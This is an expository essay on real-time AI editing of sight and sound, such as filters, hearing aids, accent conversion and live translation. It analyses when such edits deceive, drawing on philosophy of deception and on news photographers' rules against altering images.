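# Honesty obligations for AI systems that edit what people see and hear in real time

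## What live editing is and whom it affects

A live edit is a change an AI system makes to an image, a sound or someone's speech after a camera or microphone captures it and before anyone sees or hears the result, with no time for a person to review it. Examples are the changes made by a video-call filter that smooths a face, a hearing aid that turns down traffic and turns up a companion's voice, and a program that translates spoken Spanish into English in what sounds like the same person's voice. Newspapers have long had rules about how far a photographer may retouch a picture, but live edits happen in places those rules never covered, such as conversations.

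### One edit, step by step

*Semantic Hearing* (Veluri, Itani and colleagues, 2023) describes one example of live editing, a prototype headset that lets wearers choose which sounds they hear. A hiker might keep birdsong and block out other hikers' chatter. Someone on a busy street might keep little besides sirens and car horns.

The headset cancels outside sound, as ordinary noise-cancelling headphones do, so the system starts from near silence. Meanwhile, a microphone at each ear picks up that sound and sends it to a phone in blocks of 10 milliseconds (ms).

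In the next step, recognition, a neural network (a program that has learned its task from examples) converts each block into a grid of numbers, x. From x and the wearer's choice, q, from a menu of 20 classes of sound, the network computes a mask, m = M(x, q), which holds one weight for every number in the grid. The edit happens when the network applies the mask, which shrinks the numbers that belong to chatter and preserves those that belong to birdsong. The network then turns the result back into sound.

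Then the headset plays the result, with slightly different timing and loudness at each ear so that the bird still seems to be in the right tree. Listeners asked to locate the edited sounds were typically off by 22.5 degrees, about the same as for clean sounds with no noise around them, so a sound's direction gives the wearer little hint that software has edited it.

Face filters process video in the same stages. The camera delivers a frame, the software finds the eyes, mouth and outline of the face, a model redraws them, and the call program sends the new frame.

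The editing has to be fast because the hiker can see the path as well as hear it, and the sound must not lag behind the sight. Veluri and colleagues put the limit from microphone to ear at 20 to 50 ms. Filling the buffer takes 10 ms, running the network on an iPhone 11 takes another 6.56 ms, and moving audio in and out through the phone's operating system adds about 4 ms. That is already just over 20 ms, which leaves no time to send the sound to a data centre, so the phone has to do the work itself. It also has to finish each block before the next one arrives.

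Earlier programs for extracting one sound from a mixture worked on a finished recording and could use all of it, a second or more. The live version has only the past and at most a few milliseconds of the future, which makes short sounds, like a knock at the door, harder to extract. On average, it raised the ratio of wanted to unwanted sound by 7.17 decibels, or roughly fivefold. That is useful, but the listener still hears an estimate of the birdsong, and some estimates will be wrong.

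Other kinds of edit have different delays. Snap's *Introducing SPECS Augmented Reality Glasses* (2026) gives a delay of 7 ms between a movement and the matching change in the display, which helps virtual objects seem fixed in the room. Krisp, a Californian company whose software changes accents on calls, quotes a delay of less than 200 ms. Translation takes longer because it often can't begin until part of the sentence has been spoken. Misiunas and Ablavatski (2025), in *Real-time speech-to-speech translation*, report a delay of two seconds for Google's system.

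A person could not check each result first. With blocks of 10 ms, they would have to approve a hundred a second, and people need about a fifth of a second just to react to a beep. Checking a hearing aid's adjustments would be even less feasible. Lake (2026) reports in *Billion-dollar tech company Starkey unveils its newest hearing aid* that a 2025 model from the American maker Starkey made more than 80 million automatic adjustments an hour, or about 22,000 a second.

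Even with a two-second delay, a person checking live translation would have to know both languages, follow the original and the translation together, and spot and repair each mistake before the listener noticed a gap. Anyone who can do that could interpret without the software. Checking therefore has to happen earlier, when the maker tests the system, or later, when somebody complains.

### The main kinds in late 2026

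The face filter, which Snapchat and Instagram made popular, is probably the most familiar kind of live editing. *Augmenting People, Places & Media* (O'Hagan, Gugenheimer and colleagues, 2023) treats it as the forerunner of digital appearances that people would wear in the street as they now do on a phone. Researchers have also used similar software to alter people's smiles during video calls.

Voice and accent conversion alters speech as the filter alters a face. Older accent tools changed the speaker's outgoing audio, so everybody on the call heard the new accent. In March 2026 Krisp released a version that adapts the speech for one listener and leaves the speaker sounding the same to everyone else, according to SiliconANGLE's *Krisp launches listener-side, real-time accent conversion* (2026). The software clarifies the phonemes (the units of sound that tell one word from another) that people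 often mishear across accents. Krisp reports its strongest results with Indian, Filipino, Latin American, African and Mandarin-accented English, which suggests whose voices it will change most often.

Augmented reality (AR) overlays add things to what a person sees. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, sells $2,195 glasses called Specs that project images into both transparent lenses. The glasses use two outward-facing cameras to interpret the surroundings and four others to track the wearer's hands.

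In *Policy and Practice Recommendations for Augmented and Mixed Reality*, Colburn, Macpherson and colleagues distinguish this see-through design from headsets that show the wearer a video of the room with virtual objects already inserted. See-through glasses add light to the wearer's own view, while a video headset controls the whole picture and can leave things out.

Nobody is likely to wear these glasses all the time yet. In *Snap's $2,195 Specs are a brilliant tech demo*, Brown (2026) describes wearing a pair for about a week, finding them heavy at 138 grams, and seeing a slightly warped and out-of-focus view even without anything the software adds.

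For now, software removes things from view mostly on video calls, where programs such as Google Meet can blur the room behind the speaker. Doing the same to a street seen through glasses is harder, because the software has to recognise whatever appears and cover it convincingly as the wearer moves. O'Hagan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a scene in which software has picked out the other people and obscured them. Glasses that hide advertisements would work in much the same way.

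Live editing of sound is already in daily use. Apple advertises noise cancellation, live translation and a hearing-aid function in its *AirPods Pro 3* earbuds. AirPods can also turn loud sounds down automatically, though Veluri and colleagues note that this feature doesn't let wearers choose which kinds of sound to hear.

Hearing aids go further. Starkey's Omega AI+, announced in October 2026, runs four neural networks at once on different parts of the sound. Its AI mode, which users of earlier models had to turn on, can now stay on all the time. A Starkey executive told Lake that many patients want the adjustment to happen "at a subconscious level". RelaJet, another maker of hearing devices, calls its system an "invisible sound editor", and the chip designer Arm repeats the phrase with approval.

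Live translation changes the most, since it replaces every word. Google (2026) says the version in Meet, its video-call service, dubs over the original speech and mimics the speaker's tone and cadence. Willison (2026) tried it in April and found that it "kind-of worked", with a short delay, a rough imitation of the voice and a choice of six languages.

Google's translating glasses, which went up for pre-order in November 2026, play the translation through small speakers in the frame that people nearby can hardly hear. Schenck (2026), in *Google's Intelligent Eyewear is great at translation*, rates the translation highly but noticed that nodding along meant responding to what the speaker had said a sentence earlier.

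### Who is involved

Four roles come up in every one of these cases, though one person can fill more than one of them. The *source* is the person or scene whose appearance, sound or words the system changes. The *perceiver* is whoever sees or hears the result. The *provider* develops the system and puts it on the market. And somebody switches the edit on, or decides that it will be on by default. (European law has a narrower term, *deployer*, for someone who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than personal purposes.)

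Live edits are classified mainly by the last of these roles. In a *sender's edit*, people change how others see or hear them. A woman who turns on a beauty filter before a call with her colleagues makes a sender's edit, because she is the source and she chose to change the face her colleagues see.

A *receiver's edit* is an edit that people apply to what they themselves see or hear. For example, a traveller might use glasses that translate a station announcement, which doesn't change what anyone else on the platform hears.

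A *third-party edit* is one that neither the source nor the perceiver chose. For example, *Krisp Launches Customer Accent Conversion for Global Contact Centers* (Fisher, 2026) describes call-centre software that changes the customer's accent only in what the agent hears. If the employer switches it on for all staff, neither the customer nor the agent chose the edit. The customer may never learn of it, since nothing changes in what the customer hears.

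When someone in a meeting turns on much the same software to follow a colleague better, that is a receiver's edit. So neither the technology nor where it runs determines which kind of edit it is. Colburn and colleagues imagine people transmitting a preferred appearance to the glasses of whoever looks at them. That would be a sender's edit, even though it happens in the receiver's glasses. They also imagine a wearer imposing on someone an appearance that person would find objectionable, which would be a receiver's edit with an unwilling source.

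Some cases fall between the kinds. The wearer of a hearing aid with an always-on AI mode chose it, perhaps once, in an audiologist's office. After that, the maker's software classifies sound as speech or noise thousands of times a second. This can still reasonably be called a receiver's edit, but the wearer chose a general policy, and the individual changes follow from the maker's design. Translation in Meet is mixed in another way, because each person on the call is a source while talking and a perceiver while listening, and Google also gives organisations controls over how the feature works for their staff.

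Edits can matter to people who didn't choose them and may not know they are sources, such as a stranger whose voice a hearing aid has just turned down. McGill, O'Hagan and colleagues (2025) worry in *Do We Need Responsible XR?* that people standing side by side could stop perceiving the same world if AI tailors each person's view to their own tastes, or to what platforms, companies and governments want them to see. This is a forecast in a position paper, and glasses like the ones Brown tested are a long way from making it happen. But two people at the same dinner table may already hear quite different sounds.

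### How a live edit differs from an edited photograph

Someone who doubts a photograph can ask for the original file and compare the two. The hiker has no original sound to compare, because the headphones hold each block of sound in a buffer for 10 ms and then replace it with the next.

Some people can still see or hear the original. A person can take the glasses off, and Google Meet keeps the original speech faintly audible under the translation, as 9to5Google reported when Google announced the feature. But a listener who needs Spanish translated into English can't check the translation by listening to the Spanish.

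A retouched photograph has an editor who reviewed and approved the result and can answer for it. With a live edit, people make their decisions beforehand. Engineers choose the training data, a product team picks the default settings, and a user taps a button, but nobody reviews each edited face or sentence. In Google's translation system, the model also determines when the translation comes out, a product director at the company told heise online in *Google Real-Time Translator*. Since no editor is there to inspect each result, any workable rule has to apply to the design and the settings.

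Often there is no record of the edited version either. Krisp's accent software "stores no raw audio", which helps privacy but makes it harder to find out later what the listener heard. A recording made elsewhere on the call might not help, because it would contain the speaker's unedited voice and could make a listener who was misled by the edit look careless. Colburn and colleagues call for research into ways of preserving AR experiences as digital heritage. Without such records, disputes would also be harder to settle.

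When a newspaper prints a doctored picture, readers know where to complain. It is less clear who owes honesty to whom, and about what, if accent software in a call centre changes a customer's "fifteen" to "fifty". The customer spoke correctly, and the agent acted in good faith on what came through the headset. The employer bought the software and switched it on to reduce misunderstandings, and the company that made it never heard the call.

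## When an edited view deceives

The call centre software turned "fifteen" into "fifty" and gave the agent a false belief, but nobody lied. It is less clear whether anyone deceived the agent, because people use "deceive" for both tricks and honest mistakes.

### Lying, misleading and deceiving

Lying has the narrowest definition. James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional one, which is that you lie when you make a statement you believe is false and intend the person you're addressing to believe it. That person doesn't have to believe the statement, and it doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there. By this definition the prisoner lied, even though he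 didn't deceive the guards about where the comrade was.

On this definition, a statement must use signs whose meaning is set by convention, such as words, Morse code or a nod. Someone who wears a wig, fakes a smile or affects a limp makes no statement, so they can't be lying. Most live edits are like this. A beauty filter is much more like a wig than a sentence, and accent software is meant to change how sentences sound without changing their content. Translation is the main exception because it produces new sentences, some of which will be false. But a mistranslation isn't normally a lie, because nobody disbelieved the sentence and wanted the listener to believe it.

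Mahon gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving has to succeed and doesn't require a statement. Kant's example is packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. An unmarried person can deceive by wearing a wedding ring. Someone can also deceive by faking an accent, even if everything they say is true, because the listener forms a false belief about the speaker.

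Philosophers use the word "mislead" in different ways. Some use it only for deceiving without lying. For example, when John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, she truthfully answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks but doesn't mention their date last night. Others, such as Thomas Carson, use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether or not anyone meant to. Carson's usage suits software better. In his sense, any edit that causes a false belief misleads, but a person who uses the edit deceives only if they wanted it to cause that belief.

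Many people feel that Mary has done something less bad than lying. In *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, Saul concludes that this preference for misleading over lying has no general justification. Her grounds, according to Webber (2023), are that the two need not differ in intention or outcome, or even much in means. Saul also finds flawed the argument that misled people share the blame because they draw the false conclusion themselves. According to the Times Higher Education review of the book, this is partly because listeners also have to do some work to understand a plain statement. She does allow that the difference may matter in special settings, such as the witness box.

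Anyone who uses a filter can offer the same defence, that they only showed a face and the viewer decided what to make of it. If Saul is right, the fact that an edit can't be a lie does very little to excuse it.

### Whether a live picture asserts anything

The philosopher Richard Moran, whom Cavedon-Taylor quotes at length in *Deepfakes*, gives a good reason to doubt that a video feed is a kind of statement, such as "this is what I look like". When someone tells you something, their words give you a reason to believe it because they present them as true, whereas a photograph gives you a reason to believe something because of what the camera recorded, even if a timer took it with nobody there. If you learn that the photographer never meant to offer the picture as a true record, it is still just as good evidence.

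A live feed from a laptop shows the room whether or not the owner remembers that the camera is on. People can still use a feed to assert something, as when a driver points a phone at a dented door and tells an insurer "this is the damage." Software that deepens the dent makes that statement false, and if the driver knows about the edit, the statement is an ordinary lie. But nobody has asserted most of what people pick up on a call, such as who looks tired or who is paying attention.

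I think a defender of filters should admit that this makes unannounced edits more worrying, because people are warier of speakers than of cameras.

 

### What people learn from a live view

In "Transparent Pictures" (1984), the philosopher Kendall Walton argued that people see through photographs much as they see through a telescope. On his view, you literally see your dead relatives when you look at an old family photograph. Cohen and Meskin set out his reasons in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*. If your ancestor had been smiling, the photograph would have looked different, whatever anyone believed. A careful painting might have looked different too, but only because the painter noticed the smile and chose to paint it. People also confuse the same things in photographs as in ordinary sight, since things that look alike in life look alike in pictures.

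A mechanical cause can't be enough for someone to see a thing by looking at its image. The philosopher Edwin Martin objected that earthquakes cause the lines on a seismogram just as mechanically, but nobody sees an earthquake by looking at a seismogram. Walton takes up this objection in *Looking Again through Photographs*. The objection matters for live edits because a cartoon avatar that moves its mouth when a caller speaks is also mechanically connected to the caller's face, but the viewer doesn't see that face.

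Cohen and Meskin reject Walton's thesis for a different reason. They argue that seeing something requires a process that carries information about where it is in relation to you. A mirror does this, because the image changes when the object moves relative to you. A photograph doesn't, because you can carry it across the room and the picture stays the same. They say the same of live video, because with a longer cable you could move the monitor twenty feet and the image wouldn't change.

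A headset that shows its wearer a video of the room passes that test, unlike a video call, because the picture changes with every turn of the head. The headphones that Veluri and colleagues built also keep the direction of each sound. Cohen and Meskin claim only that the condition is necessary for seeing, so meeting it doesn't prove that the wearer sees the room. But it does make editing a headset's video more like tampering with someone's eyesight than like retouching a picture.

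*Seeing Through Photographs* (2021) and other works still defend Walton's thesis, but one can reject it and still agree that people trust cameras readily. Cavedon-Taylor thinks people believe what a photograph shows unless they have a reason not to. Cohen and Meskin think this trust depends on background beliefs about photographs in general, and those beliefs could change.

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings act as an "epistemic backstop". They settle disputes about what people said, as the White House tapes did in Richard Nixon's case. They also encourage people to be honest, because anyone speaking in public knows that a phone may be recording. Rini fears that convincing fakes will turn recordings into another kind of testimony, only as good as the reputation of whoever made them. In one of her examples, a politician says something offensive on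 a live video call to a news programme, and the politician's staff insist that it was an actor using real-time software.

Rini is concerned with the record that people consult afterwards. A live edit can do damage earlier, by changing the experience that a witness later reports. Two people could leave the same call and honestly disagree about whether a third had sounded angry, because one of them was using software that softened voices. A recording of the unedited call would show how the speaker sounded, but not what either of them had heard.

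Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, describes the loss in terms of probability, using a definition from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal R carries the information that S is true if

P(R | S) > P(R | not S),

which means that the signal is more likely when S is true than when it is false. The more lopsided the two probabilities are, the more information the signal carries. Fallis compares videos to the stripes of the venomous coral snake. If harmless king snakes with similar stripes become more common, the stripes are a poorer guide to venom, even when the snake in front of you really is a coral snake.

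Gaze correction software redraws a caller's eyes so that they seem to look into the camera. Without it, attentive callers often seem to be looking down, because cameras usually sit above the screen. Suppose, for illustration, that a caller who is looking at you seems to meet your eyes with probability 0.6, and a caller who is reading email does so with probability 0.1. Apparent eye contact is then six times as likely from an attentive caller as from an inattentive one.

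If perfect correction is always on, both probabilities rise to 1 and eye contact carries no information. If one caller in five uses it, and nobody can tell which, the probabilities become 0.68 and 0.28, and the ratio drops from 6 to about 2.4. Callers who never used the software are also worse off, because their real eye contact now counts for less.

Fallis has received several replies. *Real Fakes* argues that fakes do damage only in relevant cases, so faked videos of politicians don't plausibly weaken what you learn from a video of your friends. That is reassuring about political fakes but not about gaze correction, which would appear in calls with friends. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, draws on research into animal signals to argue that the threat could be negligible even if false positives increased. This seems plausible for rare fakes, but it is harder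 to believe of an edit that a company has switched on by default for everybody.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, goes further and denies that people ever trusted recordings in the way Rini supposes. Habgood-Coote argues that we trust recordings as we trust thermometers, because the people who design and maintain them follow certain norms, whether or not we know who those people are. Fakes therefore weaken trust in recordings by degrees, as other broken norms already have. Newsrooms eventually developed such norms for photographs, but nobody has yet settled whether a colleague may use software to correct their gaze in a video meeting. On this account, trust in live video therefore has rather little support.

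### The argument

An argument that an edit can deceive without anyone saying anything false might run as follows:

1. People take a live feed to show how things are now.
2. The edit changes a feature that the perceiver relies on.
3. The perceiver doesn't know this, and would judge differently if they did.
4. Someone responsible for the edit knows this, or should know it.

Therefore the edit deceives.

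Suppose a candidate in a video job interview reads answers from a script with gaze correction on. The interviewer assumes the candidate is looking where the eyes on screen point, and takes steady eye contact as a sign that the answers are unrehearsed. The candidate turned the software on to create that impression, and an interviewer who knew it was on would reconsider. This is deception under any of the definitions above, even if every answer is true.

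Few cases are that clean, and each premise runs into trouble somewhere.

### Every camera processes its input

Every camera and microphone alters what it captures. Software sets the exposure, balances the colours, compresses the picture and estimates detail in low light. If processing alone made a feed misleading, every call would be misleading, and the first premise would describe a mistake that viewers make all the time.

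Walton's point about the smiling ancestor suggests a better test, which is whether a given feature of the picture would have looked different if the source had been different. Software that brightens a dim room passes this test for facial expressions, because a frown still appears as a frown. Gaze correction fails it for the eyes, which appear to look at the camera wherever the caller is looking, but passes for the rest of the face.

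The moon is a harder case. Suppose a phone camera recognises it and, while the user is still aiming, adds craters to the on-screen image that are too fine for its small lens to pick up. The same side of the moon always faces the Earth, so the added craters may well be in the right places. Someone who wants to know what the moon looks like learns something true. But if a new crater had appeared that evening, the phone would not have shown it. Someone deciding whether to buy the phone also gets a false idea of how good the lens is.

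So an accurate picture of the moon can still mislead people about the camera. The picture is also no longer evidence of how the moon looks tonight, though that matters to almost nobody except astronomers looking for changes. The first premise should therefore say only that people take a live feed to show how certain features are now, and that those features depend on what they are looking for. Noise reduction that smooths skin is harmless in a staff meeting, but in a video appointment it could remove the rash a dermatologist needs to see.

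### What viewers already expect

People have long improved their appearance, and others know it. Habgood-Coote recounts that nineteenth-century portrait studios employed artists to beautify their sitters. Viewers know that a newsreader's skin looks different off air. If they expect make-up and flattering light, a filter with the same effect gives them no false belief, and the third premise fails.

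Saul's definition of lying, which Mahon quotes, helps explain when this excuse works. Under it, speakers lie only if they believe they are in a "warranting context", roughly a situation in which saying something amounts to vouching for its truth. An actor on stage isn't in one. Something similar seems to hold for appearances. People vouch for their face when a bank is checking their identity on a call, but not when they are at a costume party.

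In a budget meeting, software that slims a caller's body probably changes nothing that anyone relies on. On a first video date, it might change something the other person relies on, and on a call with a doctor about unexplained weight loss, it certainly does. *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* (Sahebi and Montefiore, 2026) makes the same point about writing with the example of an undisclosed spell-checker, which people don't mind in a work email but would mind at a spelling bee.

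Convention excuses an edit only if the person perceiving it expects such edits, and a grandparent new to video calls may not. The edit also has to be no larger than that person expects. Someone who expects a colleague to have combed their hair for a call isn't thereby expecting software to have changed the shape of their waist.

Widespread knowledge that filters exist is a weak defence of these edits. A viewer who knows that one caller in five corrects their gaze, but not which one, can't tell whether a particular caller's eye contact is real. The viewer may avoid a false belief by trusting nobody's eye contact, but that loss of trust is itself a harm caused by the edit.

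### Feelings and gaps

Some edits may change how people feel without making them believe anything. Suppose a company's software makes its sales staff sound slightly warmer, and customers feel more at ease and buy more. Deception requires a false belief, and it isn't clear that the customers have one.

Mahon discusses a refinement of the definition under which deceiving someone requires giving them misleading evidence. Andrew deceives Ben if he convinces him that vampires exist by writing a book that purports to prove it, but not if he produces the same belief by operating on Ben's brain. A warm voice might relax customers as background music does, without affecting their beliefs, or they might relax because they take the warmth as evidence that the salesperson likes them.

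One way to find out whether customers took the warmth as evidence is to tell them about the software. If they feel foolish and want to reconsider, they probably did. If they still feel at ease, they probably didn't, and any objection to the edit would be that the company manipulated them, which can be wrong without being deceptive.

A blurred background raises a different difficulty because it hides things without replacing them. Mahon distinguishes being ignorant, such as not knowing the capital of Estonia, from being mistaken, such as thinking it's Riga. If you hide a page of the newspaper so that someone won't read about an earthquake, you keep them ignorant of it, but you don't make them believe anything false. Some philosophers count this as deception, but Mahon doubts that it is. In *Augmented Reality All Around Us*, Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller (2015) require that a deceiver wilfully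 cause someone to "fail to believe what is true". Hiding the page would meet that requirement, but they don't say that meeting it is enough to make something deception.

Mahon's distinction between keeping someone ignorant and giving them a false belief is useful for judging edits. If someone blurs a messy bedroom on a video call, everyone else can see that something is hidden and can ask about it. If a convincing office replaces the bedroom, they form a false belief. The same distinction applies to glasses that remove a person from a street. A wearer who sees a grey smudge doesn't know who is there, while one who sees empty pavement gets the impression that nobody is. It is unclear whether wearers who chose the empty pavement can deceive themselves with it, but a cyclist approaching that spot would want them to see the smudge and know that someone is there.

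### Whether deception needs a purpose

The fourth premise is the weakest, because "knows, or should know" does not require intent. Suppose Steffi tells Paul there is a talk on Lewis on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan would accept that Steffi has deceived him, but Carson, Saul and many others would not. Mahon points out that if causing a false belief were enough for deception, a white object could deceive people by looking red in a certain light.

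Wolf and colleagues consider a contrasting view, drawn from the philosopher Mark Wrathall, that deception is a kind of misperception in which a thing really does look like what we take it to be. This describes the experience of wearing AR glasses rather well. But it counts both tricks and glitches as deception, and people usually want to know which one has happened to them.

Photographic film seriously misrepresented people with dark skin, perhaps without anyone meaning to deceive. Habgood-Coote writes that until the 1980s, film and its processing were set up for white skin, and photographs often hid the faces of people with dark skin in shadows that weren't in the scene. The distortion came from the design, so it affected picture after picture whether or not the photographer intended it. A face filter or speech model trained mostly on one group of people could go wrong in the same way.

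The fourth premise includes "should know" because of cases like this. But such cases support only a charge of carelessness. A maker who never tested a product on dark skin has misled people and is to blame for it, even though the maker didn't want anyone to believe anything false.

Makers may still deceive. A company that sells gaze correction can truthfully say that it doesn't know what any particular customer is looking at. The software corrects a false impression when a customer is looking at the other person's face, just below the camera, but creates one when the customer is reading email.

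An example that Mahon takes from Annette Barnes fits gaze correction almost exactly. Evelyn has a shy rabbit living in her garden. Alyce puts a fake one there too, so that Evelyn will believe she is seeing a rabbit whichever one she sees. Evelyn sees the fake and thinks it's real. Alyce has deceived her, though Alyce couldn't have known which rabbit Evelyn would see. Likewise, whoever sells or switches on gaze correction so that viewers will believe in eye contact, whether or not there is any, intends the belief and doesn't care if it's true. When the belief is false, this is deception on Carson's definition, which requires only that the deceiver not believe it to be true.

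Wolf and colleagues suggest that someone may choose to use an AR device and then become so used to the mixture of real and virtual that deceiving others is no longer a conscious choice. For example, a person who turned on gaze correction for an interview in March may have forgotten about it by June. They are still misleading their colleagues, but it would be harsh to say that they are deceiving them, at least until a compliment on how well they listen reminds them that the correction is on.

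Whether an edit deceives or only misleads depends on what the person responsible for it knew and wanted. If they wanted the perceiver to hold the false belief, or to hold the belief whether or not it was true, the edit is a means of deception. If they merely should have known that the edit would create a false belief, it misleads and they have been negligent. The perceiver has much the same claim to be told in both cases, since the false belief does the same harm, but the responsible person deserves a different amount of blame.

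In the call centre, the first "fifty" was an error. Suppose the employer learns from complaints that the software keeps changing numbers, and leaves it running without warning the agents. The employer still doesn't want anyone to write down the wrong amount, so this isn't deception on the strict definition. Chisholm and Feehan would say it is, because they accept that people can deceive by knowingly letting a false belief stand. On either view, the customer billed for fifty has good reason to complain.

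## Correction and alteration in the newsroom

News photographers may correct how a picture looks but may not change what it shows, even if the change is tiny and they mean no harm. This rule avoids most of the difficulty about purpose. Agencies and newspapers have enforced it for more than thirty years, often in public, so there is a good record of where the distinction works and where people still argue about it.

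### The rule

In the United States, the main professional text is the code of ethics of the National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), under which members should represent their subjects accurately. Under its sixth point, quoted in iMediaEthics' *NPPA Ethics Code leads the way in the Photoshop jungle*, photographers must preserve an image's content and context when they edit it. They must also avoid any change to pictures or sound that could mislead the audience or misrepresent the people shown.

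Under an older and stricter NPPA statement, quoted in RTDNA's *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation*, altering a photograph's editorial content "in any degree" is a breach of ethics. The NPPA first approved the statement in November 1990, the year Photoshop went on sale, and added it to its bylaws in 1995, according to iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*. Neither passage mentions AI, but both apply regardless of the tool, so adding a face generated by software is as much a breach as pasting one in.

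The Associated Press (AP) and Reuters, news agencies that supply pictures to media around the world, have their own rules for editing photos, as does World Press Photo, an Amsterdam foundation that runs the best-known photojournalism contest. The three sets of rules agree on the basics, and they often allow one edit but forbid another that looks much like it. Most of the pairs of edits below come from World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation*.

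| Photographers may | Photographers may not |
| --- | --- |
| Crop out a distraction at the edge | Paint over a distraction at the edge |
| Remove dust that was on the camera's sensor | Remove a mark from someone's skin |
| Convert a picture to black and white | Shift its colours far from the originals |
| Brighten a dim scene a little | Darken a background until things in it disappear |
| Select an object and adjust its contrast | Add, move or remove the object |
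| Reduce noise, within limits | Enlarge the picture with AI that invents detail |

The Associated Press says in *Telling the Story* that photographers should make only the adjustments they need for clear and accurate reproduction. Similarly, editors may adjust the volume of a recording and reduce noise, provided they don't conceal or remove any of the content. For example, they could remove the hum from a recorded speech, but not the heckling.

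Reuters sums up its rule as "no additions or deletions", as quoted by the Polish site Fotoferia, and also forbids using tone or colour to disguise parts of an image. Its photographers may use Photoshop's cloning tool, which copies one patch of a picture over another, only to remove dust, according to an agency statement on CBS News. Reviewed's *Reuters Issues New Photoshop Rules for Photographers* lists other tools that Reuters barred, including the airbrush, automatic levels and any sharpening done inside the camera. The bans on automatic levels and in-camera sharpening suggest that, long before generative AI, Reuters was wary of letting software decide how a news picture should look.

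In 2023, the AP barred its journalists from using generative tools to add or remove anything in a photograph, video or sound recording. It will publish an AI-generated image only when the image is itself the news, and will label it. Reuters' ban on additions and deletions covers generative tools without naming them.

World Press Photo has the most detailed rules. It bans generated images and generative fill, which adds invented content to part of a picture. It allows limited use of AI for noise reduction or automatic colour, as long as the software doesn't add information or remove any that the camera captured. AI enlargers such as Adobe Super Resolution break the rules because the detail they add is invented.

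World Press Photo's *2026 Contest Judging Procedures* also exclude smartphone pictures taken in portrait mode, which typically blurs the background, or in high dynamic range, which typically merges several exposures. Of all the newsroom rules, this one comes closest to covering live edits, because in both modes the phone itself edits the picture within moments of the shutter press.

In 2023 the World Press Photo contest planned to admit AI images to one experimental category but dropped the plan after photographers protested, according to PetaPixel's *World Press Photo Contest Backtracks on AI After Photographer Backlash* (2023). The ban on AI images still applies to the 2027 contest, which opened for entries on 1 December 2026, according to World Press Photo's *Frequently asked questions*.

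### Adding, moving and removing

On 31 March 2003 the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page photograph by its staff photographer Brian Walski. It showed a British soldier near Basra gesturing at Iraqi civilians to take cover, while a man carrying a child seemed to look towards him. Walski had combined two frames taken moments apart, using the soldier from one and the man from the other. The Hartford Courant also ran the picture, and an employee there noticed that some people in the background appeared twice. When editors reached Walski by phone in Iraq, he admitted combining the frames, and the Times dismissed him.

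Walski's picture told readers nothing false about who was at the scene, or even about what was going on. But it showed a gesture and a glance coinciding in a way that no camera had recorded, and the ban on moving content is meant to prevent this kind of change.

In August 2006 Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelancer who worked for Reuters, used the cloning tool to thicken and darken the smoke in a photograph of Beirut after an Israeli air raid. Bloggers noticed that the same puffs of smoke repeated in a regular pattern. Reuters withdrew the picture, then found another in which Hajj had turned one flare falling from an Israeli jet into three. The agency stopped working with him and removed all 920 of his photographs from its database. Sterile Eye's *Rules of Manipulation* (2011) traces Reuters' detailed rules on Photoshop to this affair.

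Narciso Contreras, who had shared a Pulitzer Prize for the AP's coverage of the war in Syria, made a much smaller change. In September 2013 he photographed a rebel fighter taking cover, with a colleague's video camera lying in the lower left corner, and he cloned some of the ground over the camera. Nobody noticed, but he told the AP himself some months later. In January 2014 the agency cut its ties with him and removed about 500 of his pictures from its public archive, although its editors had checked them and found no other alterations.

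Some people thought the AP was too harsh in penalizing an alteration that didn't affect a picture's meaning, according to a column by the Toronto Star's public editor on the Canadian Journalism Foundation's site. The public editor sided with the AP, and the Star's visuals editor agreed "totally".

Contreras might have been able to crop out the video camera, since it was in a corner of the picture. The AP allows cropping, and viewers would have known just as little about the camera. But a crop leaves everything still in the frame as it was photographed, and viewers know that the scene continues past the edge. Contreras's cloning gave them a false belief, if only about a patch of ground, because it showed bare ground where the video camera had been.

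### Why a good excuse doesn't help

Hajj said he had been trying to remove dust marks and had made mistakes because he was working in bad light. It's hard to believe that anyone would turn one flare into three by accident. His editors couldn't have proved what he intended, but because the rule was about content, they only had to establish that the published smoke wasn't the smoke he had photographed.

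A rule about content also means photographers don't have to decide which details matter. The video camera must have seemed irrelevant to Contreras, but it might be the most interesting thing in the picture to a historian who wanted to know how many journalists were at the front, or whether fighters behaved differently when somebody was filming. Newspapers can't predict what readers will want to learn from a photograph in thirty years, so the safest policy is to leave everything in.

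If a news agency allowed harmless alterations, its customers would have to trust its judgement of what is harmless every time they bought a picture. The AP can sell its photographs as records partly because it doesn't make that judgement.

Some rules in the codes do depend on intention or effect. The NPPA's sixth point forbids manipulation that can mislead, which depends on the viewer, unlike its older ban on alteration "in any degree". The French news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) bans editing that gives a misleading or false picture of events, according to The Conversation's *How news organisations decide whether a photo is too edited*.

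World Press Photo considers intention only when a photographer may have staged a scene. Photographers must not intend to mislead by staging or recreating events, though they may direct someone for a portrait if they explain this in the caption. Judges have to rely on the photographer's intention and the caption because staging leaves no trace in the image file, which accurately records what was in front of the camera.

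### How dark is too dark

The rule is vaguest on toning, which means changing a picture's brightness, contrast and colour. The codes rely on words like "minor", "normal", "excessive" and "extreme", which don't give photographers a clear limit. Campbell (2014), in *Integrity of the Image*, surveyed 45 professionals in 15 countries for World Press Photo and found that they agreed about changes to content. They also agreed that minor adjustments were acceptable and excessive ones weren't, but this is little help without an agreed definition of "excessive".

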